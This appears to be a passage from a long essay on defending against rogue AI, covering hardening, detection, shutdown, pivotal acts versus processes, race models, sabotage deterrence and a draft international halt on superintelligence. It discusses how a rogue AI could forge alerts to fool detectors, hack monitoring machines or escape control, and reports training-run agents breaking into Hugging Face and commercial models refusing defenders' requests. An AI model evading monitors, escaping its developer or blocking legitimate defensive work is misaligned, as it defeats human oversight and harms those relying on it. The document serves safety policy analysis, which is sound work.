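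A commenter who works on hardware and software systems replied that engineers can already build machines that are effectively impossible to hack remotely. These machines run only code that nobody can modify, accept no outside programs, and use several computers that check one another's results. Rowhammer generally works only if the target runs the attacker's code, and the commenter knew of no real attack that had used it in the eight years since its discovery.

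This approach suits a satellite or a shutdown device, which has a single function, but not cloud servers, which run other people's code and are where a rogue AI would probably run. The servers' owners have to keep finding and repairing flaws, as the organisations in Project Glasswing have been doing since April.

If hardening worked against a superintelligence, it would work no matter who had built the AI. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, it would protect people both from misaligned AI and from criminals, hostile states or companies using obedient AI, and would even make open-source AI acceptably safe. A developer that aligns only its own AI provides none of these protections.

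### The detection dilemma

Detection is harder to specify. The same engineer doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any particular behaviour, and asked how a detector would distinguish a rogue AI from criminals, intelligence agencies, or researchers testing a system's defences. Another commenter argued that every possible detector has a serious weakness:

- An imprecise detector that reacts quickly shuts down practically every computer.
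- An imprecise detector that reacts reluctantly lets a rogue AI go unnoticed.
- A precise detector that nobody updates has to be right from the start, without ever using newer AI or being tested against it.
- A precise detector that people keep updating gives a rogue AI more to attack, including the programmers who write the updates.

Imprecision is a particular problem because rogue AIs should be rare. Suppose detectors watch 10,000 data centres, one of which is running a rogue AI, and each day they falsely flag 1 percent of the others. People could review these 100 or so false alarms a day, but emitters that fired automatically would wreck about 100 harmless data centres a day. Critch's example also covers the internet of things, meaning internet-connected household and industrial devices. If there are 10 billion devices and one in 10,000 sets off a false alarm each day, people would have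 to review a million alarms a day. At an hour per alarm, this would take 125,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

The engineer sketched a design that makes a detector harder to attack. Many machines inspect network traffic, and each can contact a central supervisor only through a simple separate device that sends messages in a fixed format. A rogue AI that hacks an inspecting machine can put false details in an alert, but it can't send the supervisor anything else. Each machine also sends the supervisor a constant signal, so a crash doesn't go unnoticed. People review every alert, along with the traffic that caused it, before anyone acts.

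The engineer conceded that a rogue AI might still fool the reviewers with a forged alert and so direct the shutdown at a target of its choice. The detector could also fail to recognise a rogue AI even if nobody hacked it. If either error was too common, the system might not be worth building. The other commenter still thought updates were a weakness, because a detector for something so poorly understood would need them often.

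Having several companies run their own detectors helps somewhat, since a rogue AI that deceives one detector may not deceive another. This advantage disappears if the companies all buy the same detector and install the same updates.

#### A real intrusion

In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI training run broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the break-in using language models that sort its security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

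Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, and at first neither did OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. If the world had relied on OpenAI to report its own escaped agents, it would have learned of the attack later.

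This is encouraging evidence for distributed detection, but the agents still had a weekend to move through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. A much more capable AI might need less time and hide better. Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own machines, so OpenAI had to stop them at the source.

### Deciding when to respond

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident calls for an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want developers to rehearse escalating warnings, and governments to consider making incident reports mandatory.

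Governments will also want to know who is responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the research organisation RAND, participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key need, because it would shape the international response.

Sharing the decision changes which mistakes are likely. Suppose five governments review each alarm, and each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it, whether the alarm is real or false. A government deciding alone would order a shutdown for 10 percent of false alarms and miss 10 percent of real threats. If any three of the five had to agree, both error rates would fall below 1 percent. If all five had to agree, mistaken shutdowns would almost disappear, but the governments would fail to act on 41 percent of real threats. These figures hold only if the governments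 make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same forged alert, five reviews may be no more accurate than one.

### Shutting the equipment down

The engineer suspected that non-nuclear pulse emitters would still need explosive charges, which would make Critch's network more like a fleet of missiles. The engineer also asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the rogue AI appeared to be in China or Russia.

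*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice and worldwide. Nuclear explosions in space produce electromagnetic pulses over large areas, but it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and other nuclear powers would probably think they were under attack. Vermeer did not examine high-powered microwave weapons further, though they are closer to Critch's idea, because they seemed too hard to use on a global scale.

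The United States might find it easier to disrupt the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the country, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a rogue AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and even if it worked, it would only contain the AI.

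Vermeer concludes that fast unilateral action would probably not be enough, but that coordination before a crisis could make effective local, regional and national responses possible. This adds a practical argument for Critch's proposal to his political one. For example, a data centre's owner who has agreed to a shutdown procedure can cut the power without a pulse emitter.

Ordinary measures may have been enough against the AI of early 2026. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against people trying to shut them down. Developers have since built more capable models.

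### Who should hold the shutdown tools

In his earlier essay against pivotal-act intentions, Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or a country is developing AGI unsafely. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan and build these tools.

A company might use its AGI to design or carry out a pivotal act, and the AGI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways that nobody understands. The company's plan would also frighten its competitors. Critch would have developers help governments with regulation but not make all the decisions.

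Keeping the tools out of developers' hands also means somebody else can shut down a developer's own AI. But governments could misuse the tools too. A state that could disable any data centre on Earth could cripple another country's economy during a trade dispute and blame a rogue AI. This is a reason to leave the devices under local control and to require several states to authorise their use across borders. Governments would also need their own technical staff, or they would depend on developers to tell them when a developer's AI had gone rogue.

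### Countries that refuse

Yudkowsky asked what violence Critch had in mind against countries that would not let anyone monitor their computers. He asked whether AI drones would kill the leaders who objected, and who would control the drones. Critch doesn't answer these questions in his essay.

A process can begin without every country. A country that secures its own computers is safer even if its neighbours don't follow, and others may join when they see that the equipment works. Detection and shutdown would leave a gap, because a rogue AI could run in a country that refused to take part. The participants would then have to accept the gap, offer the country something in return for joining, or use force. If ten states bombed an eleventh's data centres, several actors would be involved, but the eleventh state would still not have consented, just as if a single company had attacked it.

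One commenter suggested that perhaps nobody can currently name a route to a pivotal outcome that avoids politically unacceptable measures. The voluntary parts of the immune system seem politically acceptable, but nobody has shown that they would end the risk period on their own.

### What sharing the work changes

Spreading a task over many actors changes who consents to it, how fast it happens and who can catch mistakes, but it doesn't by itself lower P, the capability the task requires. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 80, and recognising a well-hidden rogue AI takes a detector with a capability of 90. That requirement is the same whether one company runs the detector or 50 states each run a copy. With 50 copies, there are 50 dangerous systems, and each state has to keep its own under control.

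Dividing the work by function can help because most parts may need an ability level much lower than 90, but the hardest part still needs 90. Consent lowers the required level only when it makes the task easier. For example, an AI needs far less ability to read monitoring equipment installed by a data centre's owner than to find a hidden data centre and break into it.

Vermeer discusses one part of the process that would have to be very capable, a "hunter/killer" AI that would spread from computer to computer to find and remove a rogue AI. It would have to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects it may not be able to do both. Its main advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. A consortium of states could supply more data centres than one company, but the hunter/killer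 would still have to be aligned or controllable.

| Part | Possible owners | What current AI can do | What would need more capable AI | What needs no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Manufacturers, software makers, network operators | Find flaws and help to repair them | Securing general-purpose computers against a superintelligence | Single-purpose devices whose code nobody can change |
| Detection | Cloud companies, network operators, national agencies | Sort alerts and reconstruct intrusions | Recognising a superhuman AI that is hiding | Keeping records and reporting incidents |
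| Decision | Governments, under agreed rules | Summarise the evidence for reviewers | Perhaps nothing | Setting thresholds, holding drills, authorising a shutdown |
| Shutdown | Data-centre owners, power companies, states | Help to remove intruders from the owner's systems | Pursuing a rogue AI through computers worldwide | Cutting power and network connections |

Starting the parts that need no AI right away partly makes up for the slow pace of a process. If installing the equipment takes three years and the closest rival is six months behind, a process that begins when the first AGI arrives would finish far too late. Governments that begin four years earlier would need advanced AI only for the detectors and the hardest security work.

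One commenter argued that the choice between act and process would matter little once a company had an aligned AGI, because it could ask the AGI which was better. Another pointed out that a process might be finished by then and might prevent anyone from building an autonomous AGI until researchers had solved alignment. The first commenter agreed this was possible, but thought a Manhattan Project for alignment was much more likely to succeed.

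### The exchange between Bensinger and Kulveit

Rob Bensinger of MIRI did not object to considering pivotal processes, and said people should choose one if it turned out to be the plan most likely to succeed. But he had four worries about limiting the search for a plan to processes.

He guessed that something more local and discrete would be necessary, even if it was much milder than melting all GPUs. He also thought the problem was already so constrained that nobody should rule out options in advance. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that the concept of a pivotal act also narrows the search. It may lead people to overlook a process with, say, an 80 percent chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, or several small changes that together shift the whole field.

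If such a process led a fifth of the remaining careless developers to become careful each year, 33 percent would still be careless after five years and 11 percent after ten. That is a large improvement if the danger grows with the number of careless developers, but it may not be enough if a single one can destroy the world.

Bensinger's third worry was that many steps and actors would obscure the part of a plan that saves the world, making flaws harder to spot. Critch's one-sentence example has this problem because it includes the emitters but omits how to recognise a rogue AI, which is probably the hardest part. Describing each part of a plan and the ability it needs would fix this, and that can be done for a process as well as for an act.

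Finally, Bensinger feared that committees and delays would doom projects that might otherwise succeed. He distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented any harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Bensinger expected careful AI developers to already be slower than careless ones, so extra steps might make them miss their chance or cut corners. This is a strong objection to adding a committee once a project has AGI, but a weaker one to work governments do beforehand.

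#### Gradual change and sudden change

Kulveit traced much of the disagreement to assumptions about continuity. *Continuity Assumptions* describes a "Discrete World", in which weak systems are harmless but can't help with alignment, while strong systems could help but kill everyone by default if they are unaligned. The distinction between weak and pivotal acts is part of this view. There, methods that work on weak systems usually fail on strong ones, and people get no warning. Kulveit noticed that people at MIRI tended to expect sudden jumps in AI designs and abilities, and to hope for sudden rescues. He suspected that all these views came from a shared intuition, and that the arguments for them came later.

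Bensinger denied believing that change is generally sudden. He thought some things are different in kind, and that nobody expects a washing machine to develop smoothly out of a chariot. In his view, AGI is an invention that at some point starts to work, and general intelligence is very powerful. If both claims are true, people will have to act fast, and this conclusion requires no further assumption about continuity.

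The break-in at Hugging Face fits Kulveit's picture somewhat better than a strict Discrete World, since agents escaped their developer's control on a scale people could recover from. Bensinger could answer that those agents were not AGI, so the incident is little evidence of what happens after AGI is invented.

Kulveit and Bensinger also disagreed about how much risk to accept. A plan with a 20 percent chance of saving humanity is attractive if the chance is otherwise 2 percent, but reckless if it is otherwise 50 percent. Kulveit thought that pessimists might therefore favour dramatic acts with unpredictable effects. Bensinger agreed in general, but said he saw a pivotal act as a specific key for a specific lock rather than a gamble.

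Kulveit gave planned pivotal acts about a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger thought that, if humanity is saved, there is about the same chance that a pivotal process will be how it happens. Neither explained how he reached his number. Bensinger argued that even someone who saw only a 10 percent chance that a pivotal act would prove necessary should not make the idea harder to discuss. He offered to encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously if Critch and Kulveit would do the same for pivotal acts.

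## How a plan to act alone changes what rivals do

Bensinger wanted people to be free to discuss pivotal acts. Critch objects when an AI company goes further and plans to shut down its rivals by force. In his essay against pivotal-act intentions, he argues that such a plan does harm for years before anyone acts on it.

The company has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust neighbouring institutions, which will then stop wanting to work with them. He also expects that as the company grows and its staff no longer all know one another, a newcomer who voices an ordinary outside opinion may seem disloyal. If the company builds a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, even if waiting would be safer.

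Competitors will hear of the plan, for instance from people who leave the project. They will conclude that whoever finishes first decides the future, including whose alignment ideas get tried. They may also fear for their own safety, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Both are reasons to hurry and take more risks. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that side effects like these might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it from happening.

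All this is a prediction. Critch gives no example of a company that a plan to act alone has damaged, and he was relieved that the leading developers did not seem to have such a plan.

### What governments would see

Governments would have even more to fear than competitors. Many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts require a company to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it only for one limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that the same power would let the company "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", and that states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how forcefully governments would respond. Restricting computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success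 by historical standards, but Christiano gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

Rivals may respond to the advantage even if it isn't real. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are unsure that AI could ever provide such an advantage, since a country would also have to limit nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. But if US adversaries believe that AI might let the United States destroy them as independent states, they may be tempted to attack first. Private ownership of the AI may not reassure them. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military thinkers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

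The United States could promise to use its AI only against dangerous projects, but Patell and Guest explain why rivals might not believe it. Breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation, but that harm is small next to the gains from dominating the world, so even an aggressive government could make the promise and wait for a chance to break it. A sincere government might also change its mind once it had the power, or lose office to a less sincere one.

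But a promise can help without being fully convincing. Suppose a rival state sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States will then get it, and an 80 percent chance that the United States will use it to destroy the rival. Multiplied together, these give the rival a 28 percent chance of being destroyed. If promises and safeguards reduce the last figure from 80 to 40 percent, the overall chance falls to 14 percent, which may be too low to justify risking a nuclear war. An announced plan to act alone would instead increase the danger the rival sees.

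### A game with two developers

A short forum post, *Claim*, uses a simple game to examine whether such a plan makes rivals race. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or hold back. Each gets 0 if neither races, and −1 if there is a catastrophe. A developer gets *a* if it builds the first aligned AI, and *b* if its rival does. Each attempt to build the AI has probability *p* of producing a misaligned one, which causes a catastrophe.

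Suppose first that the winner stops everybody else, as in a pivotal act. Then there is only one attempt, even if both race. A developer facing a racing rival can expect:

- (1 − p)(a + b)/2 − p if it races too, because each wins half the time
- (1 − p)b − p if it holds back

The risk is the same in both cases and cancels out, so racing is the better reply whenever a is greater than b. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds the same cancellation in a more elaborate model where developers choose when to deploy their AI. Nuclear deterrence relies on the opposite intuition, that the prospect of a large enough shared disaster restrains everyone.

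Now suppose nobody plans to stop anyone. If both race, both finish their AIs, and humanity survives only if both are aligned. Racing against a racing rival is then worth (1 − p)²(a + b)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²], while holding back is still worth (1 − p)b − p. Racing is better only if

a > [(1 + p)b + 2p] / (1 − p).

With p = 0.2, a must exceed 1.5b + 0.5. If b is 0.2, for example, the prize has to be worth more than 0.8 without the plan, but only more than 0.2 with it.

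This supports Critch, because the plan makes racing attractive when it otherwise wouldn't be. But the plan also makes a race less deadly, because it leads to one attempt instead of two. Two attempts end in catastrophe with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, and one attempt with probability 20 percent. Suppose that without the plan there is a 30 percent chance of a race, and that otherwise nobody builds the AI. The total risk is then 10.8 percent, and the plan raises it only if a race becomes more than 54 percent likely, which is 1.8 times as likely as before. If a race was already more than about 56 percent likely, its probability can't grow by a factor of 1.8, so the plan can only reduce the total risk.

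Whether the plan does harm therefore depends on what the developers would have done without it. If its rival holds back, a developer gains by racing alone when (1 − p)a − p is positive. With p = 0.2, a must exceed 0.25. The table combines this condition with the earlier ones.

| Situation | a | b | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize, tolerable rival | 0.2 | 0.1 | Neither races, no risk | Both race or neither does, 20% or no risk |
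| Large prize, tolerable rival | 0.6 | 0.2 | One races, 20% risk | Both race, one attempt, 20% risk |
| Large prize, feared rival | 0.5 | −0.5 | Both race, 36% risk | Both race, one attempt, 20% risk |

The plan is harmful only in the first situation, where restraint would otherwise have been easy. There it makes restraint depend on trust, because each developer should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. (*Claim*, which was not carefully checked, wrongly concludes that mutual restraint could not survive even a tiny chance of a mistake.) If the plan also frightens the developers, so that b falls from 0.1 to −0.5, the threshold rises to 87.5 percent. Critch and Christiano describe this fear, which can start a race that neither developer wants.

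Some of the game's assumptions favour the plan: the winner's act always works, nobody starts a war over it, and the two AIs fail independently. If both developers relied on the same flawed alignment method, their AIs would be aligned or misaligned together, and a race would carry a 20 percent risk with or without the plan. However, the game has only two developers, which favours Critch's argument. With five racing, the chance that at least one AI is misaligned rises to 67 percent, so stopping the race after the first success prevents more harm.

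### When developers choose how careful to be

In the game, hurrying does not make a developer's AI more likely to be misaligned. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team instead chooses its precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

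Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if that value exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is zero at e = 0.5 and 50 percent at e = 1. With five teams at e = 1, it is 80 percent.

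A plan to act alone makes a rival's success look worse, which raises e. At e = 0.625, two teams choose a safety level of 0.8, so the risk is 20 percent, as in the earlier game. If the plan raises e to 0.8, the risk rises to 37.5 percent, slightly more than the 36 percent risk from two separate attempts at a safety level of 0.8. The comparison is inexact, because teams would choose different precautions if they expected both AIs to exist, but a moderate increase in hostility could cancel the plan's whole advantage.

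In this model, the danger also increases when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, and it is the same if each knows both teams' capabilities. However, teams in the model can't use this information to reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

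### Replies to Critch

In a comment on Critch's essay, Joe Collman doubted that plans for pivotal acts add much to a race that already has more than enough causes. Events since then mostly support him. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, so an openly hostile American plan could still make things worse.

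Collman also thought that a company might not be able to reassure anyone by renouncing pivotal acts. The end of the world would interfere with any large, long-term task, so an aligned AGI with such a task would have a reason to prevent it. The AGI might therefore stop dangerous projects even if its creators had not intended it to, and other companies would take this into account.

John Wentworth objected that Critch had listed the costs of aiming to act alone without comparing them with the alternative. Wentworth believed a single actor was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than governments acting together, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that have to come before it. Wentworth is right that the comparison matters, but his estimate is extreme. If acting alone is at least a hundred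 times as likely to succeed, governments' chance must be less than 1 percent, and he didn't show that it is so low.

The writer Scott Alexander looked for a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act might be a bad idea, but he thought that good people who happen to have an AI that can stop all dangerous projects should use it. He did not expect this norm to speed up the race, because good people would be just as happy if another good person succeeded. In the two-developer game, a would then equal b, which removes the reason to race.

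Unfortunately, rival companies and governments rarely trust one another. A publicly known norm is also a kind of plan, so a government that distrusts the leading company will worry about it before the company acts on it.

Alexander worried more that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned. He saw the decision as an ordinary comparison between the risk of acting now and the risk that someone else builds a misaligned AI in the meantime, and he asked whether teams would be biased in making it. Even if no team is biased, the first to act may well be one that has overestimated its own AI's safety. If three teams have misaligned AIs, and each has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly thinking its AI is safe, the chance that at least one acts is 49 percent.

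### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A state that fears a rival's AI project could also try to destroy it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeds, covertly at first, then through open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Because each state expects this, none should make the attempt.

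A company that planned a pivotal act would be an obvious target. *Superintelligence Strategy* implies that rivals who learn of the plan may attack before the AI is ready, which is a further drawback of acting alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes threats of sabotage as a possible default, which states might adopt without agreeing to it. This situation is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

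Rendall and colleagues have some doubt that the United States or China would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over a technology that officials may still regard as science fiction. But they think that if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly, a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

#### Knowing when to attack

Hendrycks gives fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as an example of a red line, an activity that would trigger sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line is set too late, because such research might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. Developers can also approach the line gradually. OpenAI's agents already complete a growing share of research tasks alone, and no particular share would obviously justify sabotage.

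Rivals also have to know how far a project has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the strategy's proponents admit. A foreign government would have to steal or negotiate for the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use threats of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it can't detect without inspections.

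In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that under most forecasts automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time for sabotage. They also deny that red lines have to be precise. US generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. But rivals may not be able to tell from outside that a training run has crossed a line, whereas an attack that shuts down the power grid is easy to notice.

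#### Whether sabotage would be enough

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks the threat of sabotage lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, partly because it might be hard to identify an attacker or retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage stops a project before it becomes dangerous, so the attacker can remain anonymous.

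But the attack has to work. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy and switch off machines before malicious software reaches them all. MIRI's analyst had seen the United States and China sabotage each other in many tabletop exercises, but the sabotage only slowed them down. A delay may be very valuable to alignment researchers, but it is a weak deterrent to a government that expects either to rule the world or to be ruled by someone else.

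RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 times what the project costs. If sabotage only destroys the project, it has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to make trying a bad bet. Rivals who can't sabotage that reliably have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on other industries or on the country itself, and these could start a war.

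Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the strategy can still help if a state races anyway, because that state would have to spend money protecting its project and its rivals would learn how determined it was. They also argue that a race to superintelligence creates a risk of war whether or not anyone adopts their strategy, and that the strategy at least gives states a series of warnings before the worst attacks.

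Those warnings depend on projects remaining vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, points out that if developers became very good at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic attacks, a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But weak security makes it easier for criminals to steal a model, or for a misaligned one to escape.

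Some researchers at RAND want instead to make coming second less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to deter conflict by increasing resilience. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the two-developer game, such measures raise b, the value of a rival's win, but they would do little about a misaligned AI that no state controlled.

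MIRI would keep deterrence but draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can monitor these far more easily than an AI's abilities, and would have more time to respond. Such a line would prevent anyone from developing advanced AI, including the states that enforced it, so states would have to give up some of its benefits.

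## An international halt, which needs no dangerous AI

States willing to give up those benefits could sign an agreement instead of relying on threats. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft of one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking) for decades if necessary. The agreement would rely mainly on inspectors, police and intelligence agencies, as controls on nuclear and chemical weapons have.

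An international halt is the strongest counterexample to the claim that safety needs dangerous AI. In the threshold model, the protective task would require only abilities people already have, so P would fall below H. The counterexample fails if states won't agree to a halt, or if the halt breaks down before anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely.

### What the draft agreement contains

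The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, where either could veto a decision. A technical body would coordinate the inspections.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 needed. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show the technical body its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody can recall models that are already public, so the draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. MIRI's team would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

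Within 120 days, states would have to register every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, and keep it where inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Monitors would track new chips from the factory onward. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

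Inspectors would then have to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden training. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would help prevent training. Inspectors could also measure power use, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Secure monitoring devices built into the chips might take two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would have to be on site. Resident inspectors might also have been enough for the two governments in the earlier example, which would not trust each other until an AI had designed a tamper-proof sensor.

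Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a demand by the Executive Council, but the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, each would keep watching the other with its own intelligence services, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The draft allows 20 of these inspections per country a year. If a hidden data centre could be at any of 200 suspicious sites, 20 visits would have a 10 percent chance of finding it, so inspectors would depend heavily on good intelligence.

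Countries outside the agreement would have almost no access to members' AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then use cyberattacks, seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware. The attackers would have to state publicly what would end the attack, and other members would agree not to retaliate. This is MIRI's answer to what should happen to countries that refuse monitoring, which Critch left open. It has the same weakness as other threats of sabotage, because nobody knows whether states would bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres.

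A halt without enforcement would be short. MIRI's team thinks that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A member could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its registered chips and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms may not deter a determined state, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

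### How long a limit on computing would last

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objects that restraint only delays the deadline while hardware and software keep improving. On the software side, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that developers need about a sixth as much computing each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶/6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. After 2.6 years it would fit under the draft's limit of 10²⁴, and after 5.1 years it would take only 10²² operations and nobody would check. The draft relies on an older estimate of a threefold yearly gain, which gives 4.2 and 8.4 years instead.

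Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a worldwide limit of 10²⁶ operations on training would not have prevented them.

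The technical body could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but not for long. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, keeping the same protection after two years would mean cutting the registration threshold from 16 chips to less than half a chip. Inspectors would soon have to monitor powerful home computers, which MIRI's team considers undesirable even if it is possible.

Better algorithms also make small hidden data centres more useful. The table shows how long different clusters would take to complete a run that needs 10²⁶ operations today, under the draft's assumptions about chip speed. The times don't account for other obstacles, such as limited memory.

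| Hidden cluster | Could inspectors find it? | Time with today's methods | Time after two years of sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Probably | 4 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 3.2 years | 1 month |
| 100 H100s | Probably difficult | 32 years | 11 months |
| 16 H100s | The draft doesn't require registration | 200 years | 5.6 years |

With today's methods, the search has to find clusters of about 1,000 chips. If research continued freely for two years, it would have to find clusters of 100.

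These figures may be too pessimistic about small projects. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. The rate may be this low because many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones, a possibility Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Companies' secret methods may also have improved faster than the public ones.

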